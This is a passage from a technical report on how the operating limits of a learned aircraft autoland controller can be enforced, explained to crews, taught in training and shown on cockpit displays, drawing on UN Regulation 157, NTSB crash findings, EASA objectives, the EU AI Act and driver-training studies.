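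Suppose the aircraft keeps its previous autoland as a fallback. That system follows a radio beam from the runway and doesn't use the camera, so haze and glare won't affect it, but many runways have no beam. The switch also happens only after something has gone wrong, so the old autoland may take control at 80 feet and 10 metres off the centreline, where nobody tested it. The old autoland's envelope has to cover the states the learned controller might leave the aircraft in, as well as the weather.

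Handing back control in a crosswind has a similar problem. The controller may be holding rudder and bank against the wind, and the pilot has to supply the same inputs the moment it disconnects. Landing by hand in haze with an 18-knot crosswind is also difficult. The crew will often do better to go around than to try to land.

Close to the ground, letting the controller continue and warning the crew can be the safest choice. In the previous section's example, 32% of the monitor's alerts were correct. Suppose that one landing in ten fails outside the envelope and one in a thousand fails inside it. After an alert, the chance of failure if the controller continues is 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.001, or about 3.3%. If a sudden takeover at 40 feet goes wrong 5% of the time, the crew should leave the controller alone unless they can see the aircraft drifting. At 1,000 feet, a go-around is much safer than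 a 3.3% chance of a bad landing, so the crew should respond to the same alert by going around.

For an advisory system, refusal means withholding the recommendation. An air traffic controller who has been following a scheduling assistant's landing order must then work out the order alone, which requires an up-to-date picture of the traffic.

### How late an alert can come

Developers can calculate how high the aircraft must be when the wind changes for the crew to have time to escape:

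h = r(t_m + t_c) + d

where r is the descent rate, t_m the monitor's delay, t_c the time the crew needs to notice, decide and act, and d the height lost before the aircraft starts to climb. With a descent rate of 11.7 feet a second, the 8-second monitor delay from the previous section, 8 seconds for the crew and a loss of 40 feet, h is about 227 feet. (All these figures are illustrative.) If the wind jumps at 200 feet, the alert comes at 107 feet, the crew acts at 13 feet, and the aircraft hits the runway before it can climb.

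An automatic go-around would start at 107 feet, and the aircraft would descend to 67 feet before climbing. The developers could therefore leave alerts above 150 feet to the crew, have the system start the go-around between 150 and 50 feet, and let the landing continue below 50. However, every false alarm between 150 and 50 feet would then cause an unnecessary go-around.

An alert can't help if the wind changes in the last 143 feet, because the aircraft descends from there to 50 feet during the monitor's delay. For those last 12 seconds, the crew depends on the margin between its 20-knot limit and the wind the controller can actually handle. The tests support relying on the controller only up to 23 knots in good visibility.

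### Timed handovers under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times for this sequence in automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

The system must refuse to start unless the driver is belted and available, the road and weather are suitable, and its self-check has passed, among other conditions. The car must show that the system is unavailable, but the rule on refusals doesn't require it to show why.

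Once the system is driving, the regulation requires it to issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, for both planned events, such as a motorway exit, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The demand for a planned event must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds, while the demand for an unplanned event must come as soon as the system detects the event.

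The system keeps driving during the demand and suspends whatever the driver was watching on the car's screens. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add one the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, though it can start at once after a severe failure. In this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

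At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The demand for a planned exit therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

An unplanned event may leave much less time. At 130 km/h the sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in just over 4 seconds. If a fallen load first appears at that distance, the car will reach it before the 10 seconds are up. The regulation therefore requires that the system can stop for a blocked lane by itself. Developers of other controllers can likewise check whether a hazard can arrive before the operator can respond. If it can, a takeover request is not a safeguard against it.

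Two other provisions of the regulation address choices that aircraft developers also face. When the driver takes over, the car may not drop automatically into another function that continuously steers or controls speed, so it can't silently switch to a simpler assistant. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start, whereas Torens and colleagues left open whether a learned function should restart after a monitor has switched it off.

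The times themselves don't apply to landing. An aircraft descends 117 feet in ten seconds, and it can't stop and turn on its hazard lights. A go-around is the nearest equivalent, but it uses fuel and leaves the crew in the same weather. The 10-second rule also doesn't show that a driver who was watching a film can understand the traffic in that time.

Manufacturers must declare in the approval documents which types of situation trigger a transition demand. Unless the manual repeats the list, a driver may not learn that a situation is on it until the warning sounds.

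### When only the manual enforces the limit

Driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision (Level 2 on SAE's scale, not EASA's) have often left it to the driver to keep the system within its operating boundary. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck in Florida at 74 miles an hour, killing the Tesla's driver. *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (Axios, 2017) reports no sign that the driver had interacted with the car in the two minutes before the crash. The road was divided but had occasional intersections. BloombergNEF reported that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, yet the software allowed it at up to 90 miles an hour.

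The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on automation. Autopilot had worked as designed. The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to stop people from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and that federal agencies verify those safeguards. It also asked for better ways to monitor drivers' attention. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* explains that people are bad at monitoring automation, and that the usual check, whether the driver is touching the steering wheel, is inadequate.

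A safeguard based on road type would not have prevented two later crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es, both in hands-free mode on interstate highways in 2024, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness.

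The drivers' behaviour contributed. One was distracted by the car's infotainment system, and the other was impaired, probably using a phone, and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. But each car was on a road where its hands-free mode would engage, and the limit that mattered was a combination of conditions. A driver who knew only that the mode could be used on motorways would not have known about that limit.

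In April letters, NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that address these systems' known limitations and include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever the hands-free system is on and to tighten its speed tolerances. It also wants new cars to record each time a system refuses to activate, which would let investigators see whether a driver had reached a boundary earlier in the trip. The board can't compel anyone to adopt these measures.

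For the landing controller, the equivalent mistake would be to print the crosswind limit in the manual but still let the autoland engage at 25 knots. The system should enforce every limit it can measure, so that the crew has to remember only the limits it can't enforce.

### What EASA expects operators to learn

Operational explainability is EASA's term for giving end users understandable information on how a system reached its results. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has ten objectives for operational explainability. The examples here are invented.

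| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the landing controller |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Identify the need for explanation for each relevant output | A go-around needs a reason, a small rudder correction doesn't |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | "Crosswind 22, limit 20" instead of "ODD exceedance" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge the system's action | The measured wind, the limit and the winds used in training |
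| EXP-13 | Fit the level of detail to the task, situation, expertise and trust | One line on approach, a page in the manual |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, where the system can be customised | Crews choose before the flight whether to see wind values |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available | The reason for a late go-around appears once the aircraft is climbing |
| EXP-16 | Provide more detail on request | The crew can call up the wind history afterwards |
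| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | The display gives wind as the reason only if wind triggered the alert |
| EXP-18 | Cover the monitors' possible outputs in training and instructions | A procedure for "outside limits" and another for "unknown" |
| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | An alert above 150 feet if the crew has to fly the go-around |

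EXP-12 comes closest to requiring that operators be told about training coverage. In it, EASA suggests that an explanation might include a clear overview of the assumptions and context used for training. This is only an example of possible content, so an applicant could leave the overview out or make it any length.

EASA notes that users in a time-critical situation may not benefit from a real-time explanation. They then have to rely on what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". A crew at 150 feet, for example, must receive nearly all of the explanation before the flight.

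EXP-18 is the most practical of the objectives because it forces the applicant to decide what people should do about each monitor output. For the landing controller, the procedures might be:

| Height | "Outside limits" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before engaging, above 1,000 ft | System refuses; crew lands by hand or diverts | System refuses; crew asks for a new wind report and tries again |
| 1,000 to 150 ft | Crew goes around | Crew goes around unless the reading returns by 500 ft |
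| 150 to 50 ft | System starts the go-around; crew checks thrust and climb | Landing continues; crew watches for drift |
| Below 50 ft | Landing continues; crew goes around if it sees drift | Same as for "outside limits" |

Writing the table can reveal questions that the monitor's designers may have missed. For example, a sensor dropout at 160 feet leads to a go-around, but one at 140 feet doesn't. The table also needs a column for low output confidence, unless the developers treat it as "outside limits".

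EXP-19 requires the information to reach the user "in a timely manner", but EASA doesn't specify a lead time, a display format or a threshold at which conditions become unsafe. Some openness is reasonable in guidance that covers everything from cockpit alerts to maintenance tools. But one applicant could warn the crew when the chance of a safe landing falls to 95% and another when it falls to 80%, and both could claim to meet the objective. The applicant should at least record how it chose its threshold, and a calculation like the 227-foot one is one way to justify the lead time.

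How binding these objectives are depends on the domain. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for smaller aeroplanes that calls for applicants to demonstrate compliance with the applicable objectives of the concept paper, but it refers to Issue 01 of that paper, which covers only Level 1 systems. Large aeroplanes already have certification rules on flight-deck design and human error. In air traffic management, EASA found no existing requirement to consider human factors in equipment design, so objectives for AI have no comparable rules to build on.

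### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that describe its capabilities and limitations, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include information about the training data. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, notice unexpected performance, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

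An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Neither date applies directly to the landing controller, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation through separate rules. When the European Commission makes rules for AI safety components under the civil aviation regulation, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

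Section 2 does not include Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Article 13's instructions are for the organisation, in this case the airline, so without Article 26, aviation's own training rules have to ensure that the airline passes the information on to the pilot.

EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, are the first step on this route. They address human factors but cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. They will not cover a controller that learned to land by trial and error until EASA extends them.

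### Translating engineering limits into operator terms

None of these rules explains how to turn an ODD with 504 cells into something a crew can use. A writer can do it in four steps:

1. Drop every limit that the system handles alone.
2. Replace parameters that the operator can't observe with cues that the operator can see.
3. Merge limits that depend on each other.
4. State what the system is likely to do beyond each remaining limit, and what the operator should do about it.

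The writer can leave a limit out of what operators are told only if the system measures it reliably, acts on it, and leaves the operator with nothing to do. Aircraft mass qualifies, because the landing controller's ODD covers every permitted mass. Camera blur doesn't quite qualify, because the monitor can detect it and keep the controller from engaging, but the crew then has to land some other way. Operators should at least see "camera" listed as a reason the controller won't engage.

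If tests show that the controller loses the centreline when the sun is ahead and less than 10 degrees above the horizon, pilots need a visible cue for that condition, because few can judge 10 degrees by eye. A clock is not much better, because the sun's rate of climb varies with the season. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the sun takes about 63 minutes to climb from the horizon to 10 degrees at the equinox, and about 92 minutes in midwinter. "If you need the sun visor to see the runway" is less precise than an angle but describes the glare itself. The developers should ask pilots to apply this cue in a simulator and count how often the pilots miss a sun angle at which the controller fails.

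The writer can merge the gust and crosswind limits, because weather reports are too coarse for a crew to apply a fine limit on gust spread. If the crew calculates crosswind from the gust speed whenever the report gives one, a single 20-knot limit covers both, with a rare exception that the writer has to leave to the monitor. For example, a 3-knot wind gusting to 19 meets that limit even though its 16-knot gust spread is outside the ODD.

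Visibility and crosswind are harder to merge because of the controller's weak spot in haze. The simplest safe choice is to require good visibility for every automatic landing. The tests support the full 20 knots of crosswind only in visibility above 6 kilometres. Airport reports give visibility in whole kilometres between 5 and 10, so a minimum of 7 leaves one step of margin. A two-part limit that allowed less crosswind in haze would still permit landings in the weak spot, which is in a light wind. The crew can't see which painted marking will cause the network to make errors, and they could easily forget a forbidden patch in the middle of a permitted range.

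The airline therefore loses some landings that the controller could have made, such as those in light winds at 3 kilometres. The developers can restore these landings if they repair the weak spot. Until then, they also have to change the operational domain, because the manual still permits landings in 2 kilometres.

For the last step, the writer needs to look at how the controller failed in tests, as well as how often. "Performance may be degraded" doesn't tell a pilot what to watch for. If the failures began with sideways drift and a late correction, the statement should describe them. Where nobody has run tests, it should admit that. The resulting statement for crews could be:

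> Use automatic landing only if the reported visibility is at least 7 km and the crosswind is no more than 20 knots. If the report gives a gust speed, use it to work out the crosswind. Do not use automatic landing if the sun is ahead and you need the visor to see the runway. Outside these limits, the aircraft may drift off the centreline and correct late. Even if it lands well, the next landing may not be safe. Nobody has tested automatic landing in visibility below 2 km, and none of its training landings had a crosswind above 20 knots. If "outside limits" appears above 150 feet, go around. From 150 to 50 feet, the aircraft starts the go-around itself, so check thrust and climb. Below 50 feet, it continues the landing, so go around if you see it drifting.

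The crew in the opening example, with an 18-knot crosswind and 3 kilometres of visibility, would know from the first sentence of the statement not to use the autoland. It leaves out the "unknown" output, which needs its own line on the checklist. It also gives no percentages, since a pilot on approach can't act differently at 96% than at 97%.

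## Teaching operators the limits before use

A crew could read a statement of limits like the one for the landing controller in about a minute, but might not need it for months. If 2% of approaches fall in the thinly trained conditions and a pilot makes ten landings a month (illustrative figures), the first such approach comes after about five months on average. The pilot then has to remember the limit, recognise from a weather report that it applies, and act on it, after dozens of landings on which it made no difference.

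The experiments in this section used drivers or online volunteers. Pilots have regular simulator training, so an airline could teach limits more thoroughly than a carmaker can. But pilots may still fail to act on a limit they know, as many of the drivers did.

### What drivers know about the limits

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, tested 60 drivers in Pennsylvania before training them. On average, the drivers correctly answered 80% of questions about lane keeping assistance, 69% about adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front), and 63% about a system that combines steering and speed control. The questions on limits were true-or-false, so a driver who guessed would get about half of them right.

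Drivers learn some limits from experience, but only the ones they happen to meet. Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, surveyed 1,822 drivers in March 2021 and asked which situations had made them turn a feature off when they wanted to use it. Of the 1,002 who used adaptive cruise control, 45% named dirty sensors, 43% complex traffic and 6% glare. Of the 461 who used lane keeping, 45% named glare and only 13% dirty sensors. A driver who knows one feature's limits could therefore guess badly about another in the same car. About a fifth of each group had never met a situation that made them turn the feature off.

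These figures show which limits drivers had experienced, but drivers may know of others. The sample was also unusual, because Klingegård and Larsson recruited through Facebook, about 85% of the users they analysed were men, and most described themselves as early adopters of technology.

Knowing more about a system's limits may not change how people use it. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) surveyed North American drivers and found that knowledge had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance among those who had already used these systems.

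### Better test scores without better decisions

Zhang and colleagues then divided their 60 drivers into three groups. All three watched a video on what the features do, how to switch them on and off, and where they become unreliable. One group also learned about overtrust and distraction. Another received corrections to its answers on the first knowledge test, and its score on adaptive cruise control rose from 62% to 91%. The group that saw only the video went from 70% to 82%. The second test repeated the questions from the first, so some of the larger gain may come from remembering the answers.

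The drivers then used the features in a simulator, with instructions to switch each one off when it reached a limit. All three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Almost all drivers (98%) switched off adaptive cruise control in heavy traffic. Only 48% switched off lane keeping where the lane lines had faded, and only 43% switched off cruise control for a dark tunnel, although the video covered lane markings and lighting. On the other hand, 42% failed to keep the combined system on through a motorway curve that it could handle.

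The simulated features kept working normally beyond their limits, so a driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel saw nothing go wrong. Similarly, a pilot who saw the landing controller land well at 22 knots could wrongly conclude that it was reliable in those conditions.

Drivers made only 34 of their 255 correct decisions to switch off (13%) before the designated start of the limit. This slightly understates how often they acted early, because in some scenarios the designated start was when the tunnel or curve came into view, and a driver could switch off after that but before reaching it.

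In a second experiment with 60 other drivers, Zhang and colleagues compared videos against lessons in a real car, and watching against practising. The lessons in the car produced larger gains in knowledge, but no version led to significantly better decisions about switching the system off. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the results don't show whether training was better than no training.

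### A dashboard and a training programme

In the doctoral thesis *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi (2020) tested two ways of getting drivers to take control at the limits of a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed. In a preliminary study with ten drivers, only four took control on a curve where a truck was parked at the roadside and a car was approaching. Seven said the car's movement had surprised them because they expected it to slow down.

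Ebadi used their comments, design sessions with ten other people and criticism from specialists to develop two dashboards. The basic one showed whether the system was on and gave a spoken request to take control 5 seconds before a hazard. The advanced one also beeped 8 seconds before the hazard and displayed an icon showing a curve, merge, intersection or object ahead. The original dashboard, included for comparison, had only a blue light that showed when the system was on. Forty-two drivers, randomly divided among the three dashboards, drove six simulated scenarios with the system on and one without it.

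In the second experiment, 36 new drivers received one of three kinds of training. One group used the computer-based programme, a set of slides with 14 scenarios, half of which required the driver to take control. Each scenario appeared as seven two-second snapshots, and the learner clicked a button to take over. Learners who missed a limit saw an explanation and tried again, up to three attempts in all. A second group read the relevant parts of a real owner's manual and took a quiz on them. A placebo group learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove ten simulated scenarios, seven of which required a takeover.

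| Group | Successful takeovers | Average time before the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original dashboard | 18.75% | 1.5 s |
| Basic dashboard | 62.5% | 4.1 s |
| Advanced dashboard | 81.25% | 6.4 s |
| Placebo training | 23.7% | 1.8 s |
| Owner's manual | 27% | 1.9 s |
| Computer-based training | 91.7% | 7.05 s |

The owner's manual result gives reason to doubt that operators will act on a written statement of limits. The drivers had just read about the limits and answered questions on them, yet they took control only slightly more often than people who had read about parking sensors.

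Ebadi doesn't report standardised effect sizes, but the analysis of variance allows an estimate. Partial eta squared, the share of variation linked to a factor once the other factors are set aside, is

η² = F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂)

where F is the test statistic and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. For takeover time, F(2, 117) = 125.9 gives 0.68 for the dashboards, and F(2, 231) = 97.4 gives 0.46 for training. Both effects are very large. The degrees of freedom also show that Ebadi treated every drive as independent, although each driver contributed several, so the evidence is weaker than the tests imply.

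The same figures suggest that the average times include drives without a takeover, probably counted as zeros. If so, drivers in the manual group who took control did so on average about 1.93 / 0.27 = 7.1 seconds before the hazard, compared with 7.7 seconds in the computer-based group. The training would then have had a much larger effect on whether drivers took control than on when they did.

Drivers with the advanced dashboard took over with 6.4 seconds left on average, before the spoken request at 5 seconds. They had already heard a beep, so they anticipated the request only in a limited sense. At an intersection with no hazard and no request, 36% of them took control, while nobody in the other two groups did. Ebadi treats these takeovers as correct because the system may not detect crossing traffic.

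The two experiments shared three scenarios: a merge, a curve and an intersection. In most cases, the computer-trained drivers took control as often as drivers with the advanced dashboard, and did so earlier and without any prompt. Ebadi ran the experiments a year apart and did not compare their results statistically. The simulated dashboards also had an unrealistic advantage, because they warned of pedestrians hidden behind a truck or a building, whom a real car's sensors could miss. Training can cover hazards that the car can't detect, but the driver has to remember it. Ebadi suggests that combining training with a dashboard may work best.

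The drivers went straight from the lesson to the simulator, so they had little time to forget what they had learned. The test also used the same types of limit as the lesson, such as roadworks and oversized trucks. None of the trained drivers took control unnecessarily in the three scenarios without hazards, which is encouraging, but nothing in those scenarios resembled a limit.

Ebadi's training worked very well, but none of the versions that Zhang and colleagues compared stood out. Ebadi's learners rehearsed the decision itself, but one of Zhang and colleagues' groups also practised, using interactive questions and video clips, so the hazards may explain more of the difference. A truck jutting into the lane looks dangerous even without a lesson on automation, while faded lines and a tunnel don't. The landing controller's limits are more like the tunnel, since an 18-knot crosswind with 3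 kilometres of visibility may not alarm a pilot who has landed in worse.

### When a list of limits sounds like a guarantee

A list of conditions in which a system may fail can imply that it works everywhere else. DeGuzman tested an alternative, responsibility-focused training, which emphasises the driver's role instead of individual limits. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared the two approaches online and found no difference in knowledge or intended reliance. Both approaches lowered trust in scenarios where the system might not work. In interviews, some people without experience of these systems seemed less interested in using them after the limitation-focused training.

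In a driving simulator, DeGuzman found that responsibility-focused training reduced long glances at a secondary task and led drivers to take control sooner when a conflict was developing, even with an attention monitor reminding everyone to watch the road. Limitation-focused training had no such benefit. The journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), adds that the benefits were greater for events that the training had covered, so specific examples are still needed alongside a general message about responsibility.

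The tone of the introduction matters as well. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a study in which 90 people drove the same car after different introductions. Half heard its system called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities. The other half heard "DriveAssist" and more about limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group came away more confident, and some were overconfident. Because the name and the training changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

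In the earlier illustrative figures for the landing controller, 98 failures per 100,000 landings, a third of the total, occurred in well-trained conditions. A crew that watches for drift only near the printed limits would be unprepared for these failures. The lesson should therefore include at least one simulated failure in permitted weather. The instructor should say plainly that tests support using the controller within the limits, but that it can still fail there.

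### Showing people how the controller behaves

Instead of describing limits, developers can show operators what a controller does in selected situations. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2018 to select critical states, in which the choice of action matters most. Their method uses Q(s, a), the controller's learned estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

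max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the developers choose.

Suppose the landing controller can steer left, straight or right, and Q is its estimated chance of a safe landing. On the centreline at 1,000 feet, the values are 0.96, 0.97 and 0.96, so the difference between the best and the average is less than 0.01. At 50 feet, drifting left, they are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.95. The average is 0.47 and the difference is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.3, only the second state is critical. (These values are illustrative.)

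An alternative is to measure how random the controller's choices are and select the states in which it strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training rewards the controller for acting randomly where the choice hardly matters, as Huang and colleagues' training did. They still found the Q-based method more reliable.

For their main study, they trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640, but it failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. They took the most critical 10% of states from 10,000 time steps of each policy's driving, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each cluster.

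Sixty people saw either critical states, randomly chosen states or a minute of continuous driving for both policies, then said how likely they would be to take control in particular situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favored the better policy, but not significantly. This group was less inclined than the others to take control from either policy in critical situations, so the method helped people distinguish the policies and also increased reliance overall.

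The earlier Pong study, with 72 people, also tested how users respond to errors in the examples. Their trust fell sharply when they saw the program make a wrong move, but not when the examples left out a state that should have been critical. The second result is more worrying for training gaps, because a controller that hasn't learned that a situation matters will leave it out of its own list of critical states. The landing controller's weak spot in haze could be missing from its list for that reason. Developers should add failures found in tests to the states selected by Q values.

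In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) choose examples for a person who can interrupt a controller and take over for a fixed time, but incurs a penalty for doing so. They show a policy summary, which is a few recorded episodes that should let the viewer reconstruct how the controller behaves. They propose three ways to score a candidate summary, each checked on episodes that the summary leaves out.

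| Aim | Score | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | Average of Var(Q from summary) / Var(Q from all episodes) | Lower |
| Reproduce the Q values | Average of (mean Q from all episodes − mean Q from summary)² | Lower |
| Predict actions | Average of log P(controller's action in each state) | Higher |

For the first two scores, several networks estimate Q from all the recorded episodes and several more from the summary alone. Each group's estimates give a mean and a variance. For the third, a separate model learns from the summary to predict the controller's actions. If it gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three actions that the controller actually took, the score is −0.34. If a model trained on another summary gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is −1.01, so the first summary is better. A genetic algorithm searches for a good summary by repeatedly mixing episodes from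 high-scoring summaries.

Menkes and colleagues tested only the third score with users on the takeover task. They built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but could only accelerate, or only brake, in the leftmost lane. After watching five episodes, 160 participants saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring summary did better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

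This shows that the choice of episodes matters, but not that a summary is better than a sentence such as "It drives badly in the left lane." In a pilot study where participants had to pick out the summarised controller from several others, those who saw a summary with collisions tended to favour scenes with collisions, even when the speeds and lane changes didn't match. One dramatic crash in a lesson on automatic landing could similarly distract pilots from the slow drift that precedes most failures.

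The third score also averages over the situations in the recordings, so a summary can score well while omitting a rare failure. Menkes and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that behaviour on an open road may be common in the data but irrelevant to deciding whether to take over.

### What to teach about the training data

Participants in these experiments were taught a system's limits or shown its behaviour. None of the experiments tested descriptions of training data, so they offer only indirect guidance on how to teach operators about training coverage.

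A list is the easiest format to write, but the closest evidence for it is discouraging. Ebadi's manual group and DeGuzman's limitation-focused group both learned about conditions in which a system might fail, and neither gained much in the simulator. A list of training conditions could be even less useful, because the pilot also has to work out what each condition means for performance. A pilot who reads "Only 40 training landings combined strong crosswinds, strong gusts and poor visibility" still doesn't know what to do in those conditions.

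A coverage map would show combinations of conditions, such as crosswind and visibility, that are hard to see in a list. None of the experiments described here used one. If the developers shaded the landing controller's map by the number of training landings, the weak spot at 6 knots and 5 kilometres would look like one of the safest places on it. They should colour the map by test results, mark untested areas separately, and show training density on a second map that instructors can use to explain why some areas are uncertain.

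Showing operators examples on both sides of a limit has the best indirect support. Ebadi's programme mixed scenarios that required a takeover with others that didn't, although the scenarios were not matched pairs. For the landing controller, an instructor could show an approach with an 18-knot crosswind and 9 kilometres of visibility, then the same approach with 3 kilometres of visibility. Each time, the pilot decides whether to use the autoland and then watches the result. Since the controller may land safely in the second case, the instructor should show several landings in those conditions, including a failure, and give the proportion that failed in tests.

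### After a model update

Retraining the controller can change its limits without changing anything in the cockpit. Suppose the developers add hazy landings to the training data, and new tests support automatic landing in visibility down to 4 kilometres instead of 7, but in crosswinds of only 16 knots instead of 20. The lower wind limit matters more, because a pilot who overlooks it will use the controller where it may fail, and years of good landings at 18 knots will make that seem safe. Overlooking the new visibility limit only leads a pilot to land by hand unnecessarily. The briefing should therefore start with what crews may no longer do.

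While the airline is updating its aircraft, a pilot may fly both versions in one day. The simplest safe rule is to use the stricter value of each limit, 7 kilometres and 16 knots, on every aircraft until the last one has the new software.

An update can also change the situations in which a controller fails, even if its limits stay the same. Huang and colleagues' two policies crashed at similar rates but failed in different situations, and people who saw the critical states of both could tell them apart. Unlike a pilot with years of experience on the old version, those people had no habits to unlearn. Menkes and colleagues assume a fixed controller, so developers would have to produce a new summary after each update.

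To decide what to teach, the developers can run both versions through the same 10,000 simulated approaches. Suppose the old version fails on 120 and the new one on 100, but 60 of the new failures are on approaches that the old version landed safely. The update is an improvement on average, but crews' experience is now misleading for those 60 approaches, so most of the examples in the new lesson should come from them. If the update changes what the monitor's alerts mean, EASA's objective EXP-18 on training and instructions applies to that change too. Reading the manual did little for Ebadi's drivers, so the airline should have crews practise the changed cases in a simulator as well as sending them a bulletin.

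## Showing envelope status during operation

A pilot who learned the limits months ago may not recall the right one during an approach, so the cockpit display has to help. Its designers must decide whether to show a simple status or a continuous margin, and whether to show anything while conditions are good. They must also decide whether to alert once or in stages, what the alert should say, and whether pilots should see, hear or feel it. Most of the relevant experiments tested drivers, though a few tested pilots.

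### A simple status or a continuous margin

In the opening example, the display shows the same autoland label in haze and an 18-knot crosswind as in still air. A continuous display would show how much margin remains.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested such a display for a cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.28 g. A shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen represented the car ahead. It moved down the screen as the gap closed, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, but became a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the point where the cruise control reached its braking limit.

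Twenty-four drivers, some with the display and some without, each completed four 20-minute simulated drives. In the heavy-traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could match. Drivers with the display braked more often at these moments. They reacted about equally fast however long the failure lasted, while the other group reacted more slowly to longer failures. The display group had no collisions and the other group had five. Seppelt and Lee give p = 0.025 for that difference, but their test is unreliable with only five collisions. An exact test gives 0.06, and both tests assume that the collisions were independent, although one driver may have had several. The comparison group had no warning of any kind, so the experiment doesn't show that a continuous display is better than an alarm.

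The display had no measurable benefit in rain, when the radar lost the car ahead for up to 5 seconds at a time. The shape froze during each loss, and its colour faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier. Drivers tended not to use cruise control in the rain, so they encountered few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think that the fading hid the freezing, which was the real sign of a sensor failure.

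Other displays show the system's uncertainty instead of its distance from a limit. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues in which seven bars on the instrument panel showed an automated car's uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars could spend longer on other tasks than drivers without them, yet took over control faster.

Kunze and colleagues' display was an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The rate rose from 50 beats a minute in visibility of about 1,000 metres to 140 in visibility of about 90 metres. Thirty-four drivers, some with the display and some without, worked on a visual search task while a simulated car drove itself through fog of varying density. The automation failed once and issued a takeover request 7 seconds before a collision. Drivers with the display took over more safely and adjusted where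 they looked to the level of uncertainty. Both groups could see the fog, so the display helped by showing what the fog meant for the car. A crew landing in haze can likewise see the haze but may not know what it means for the controller.

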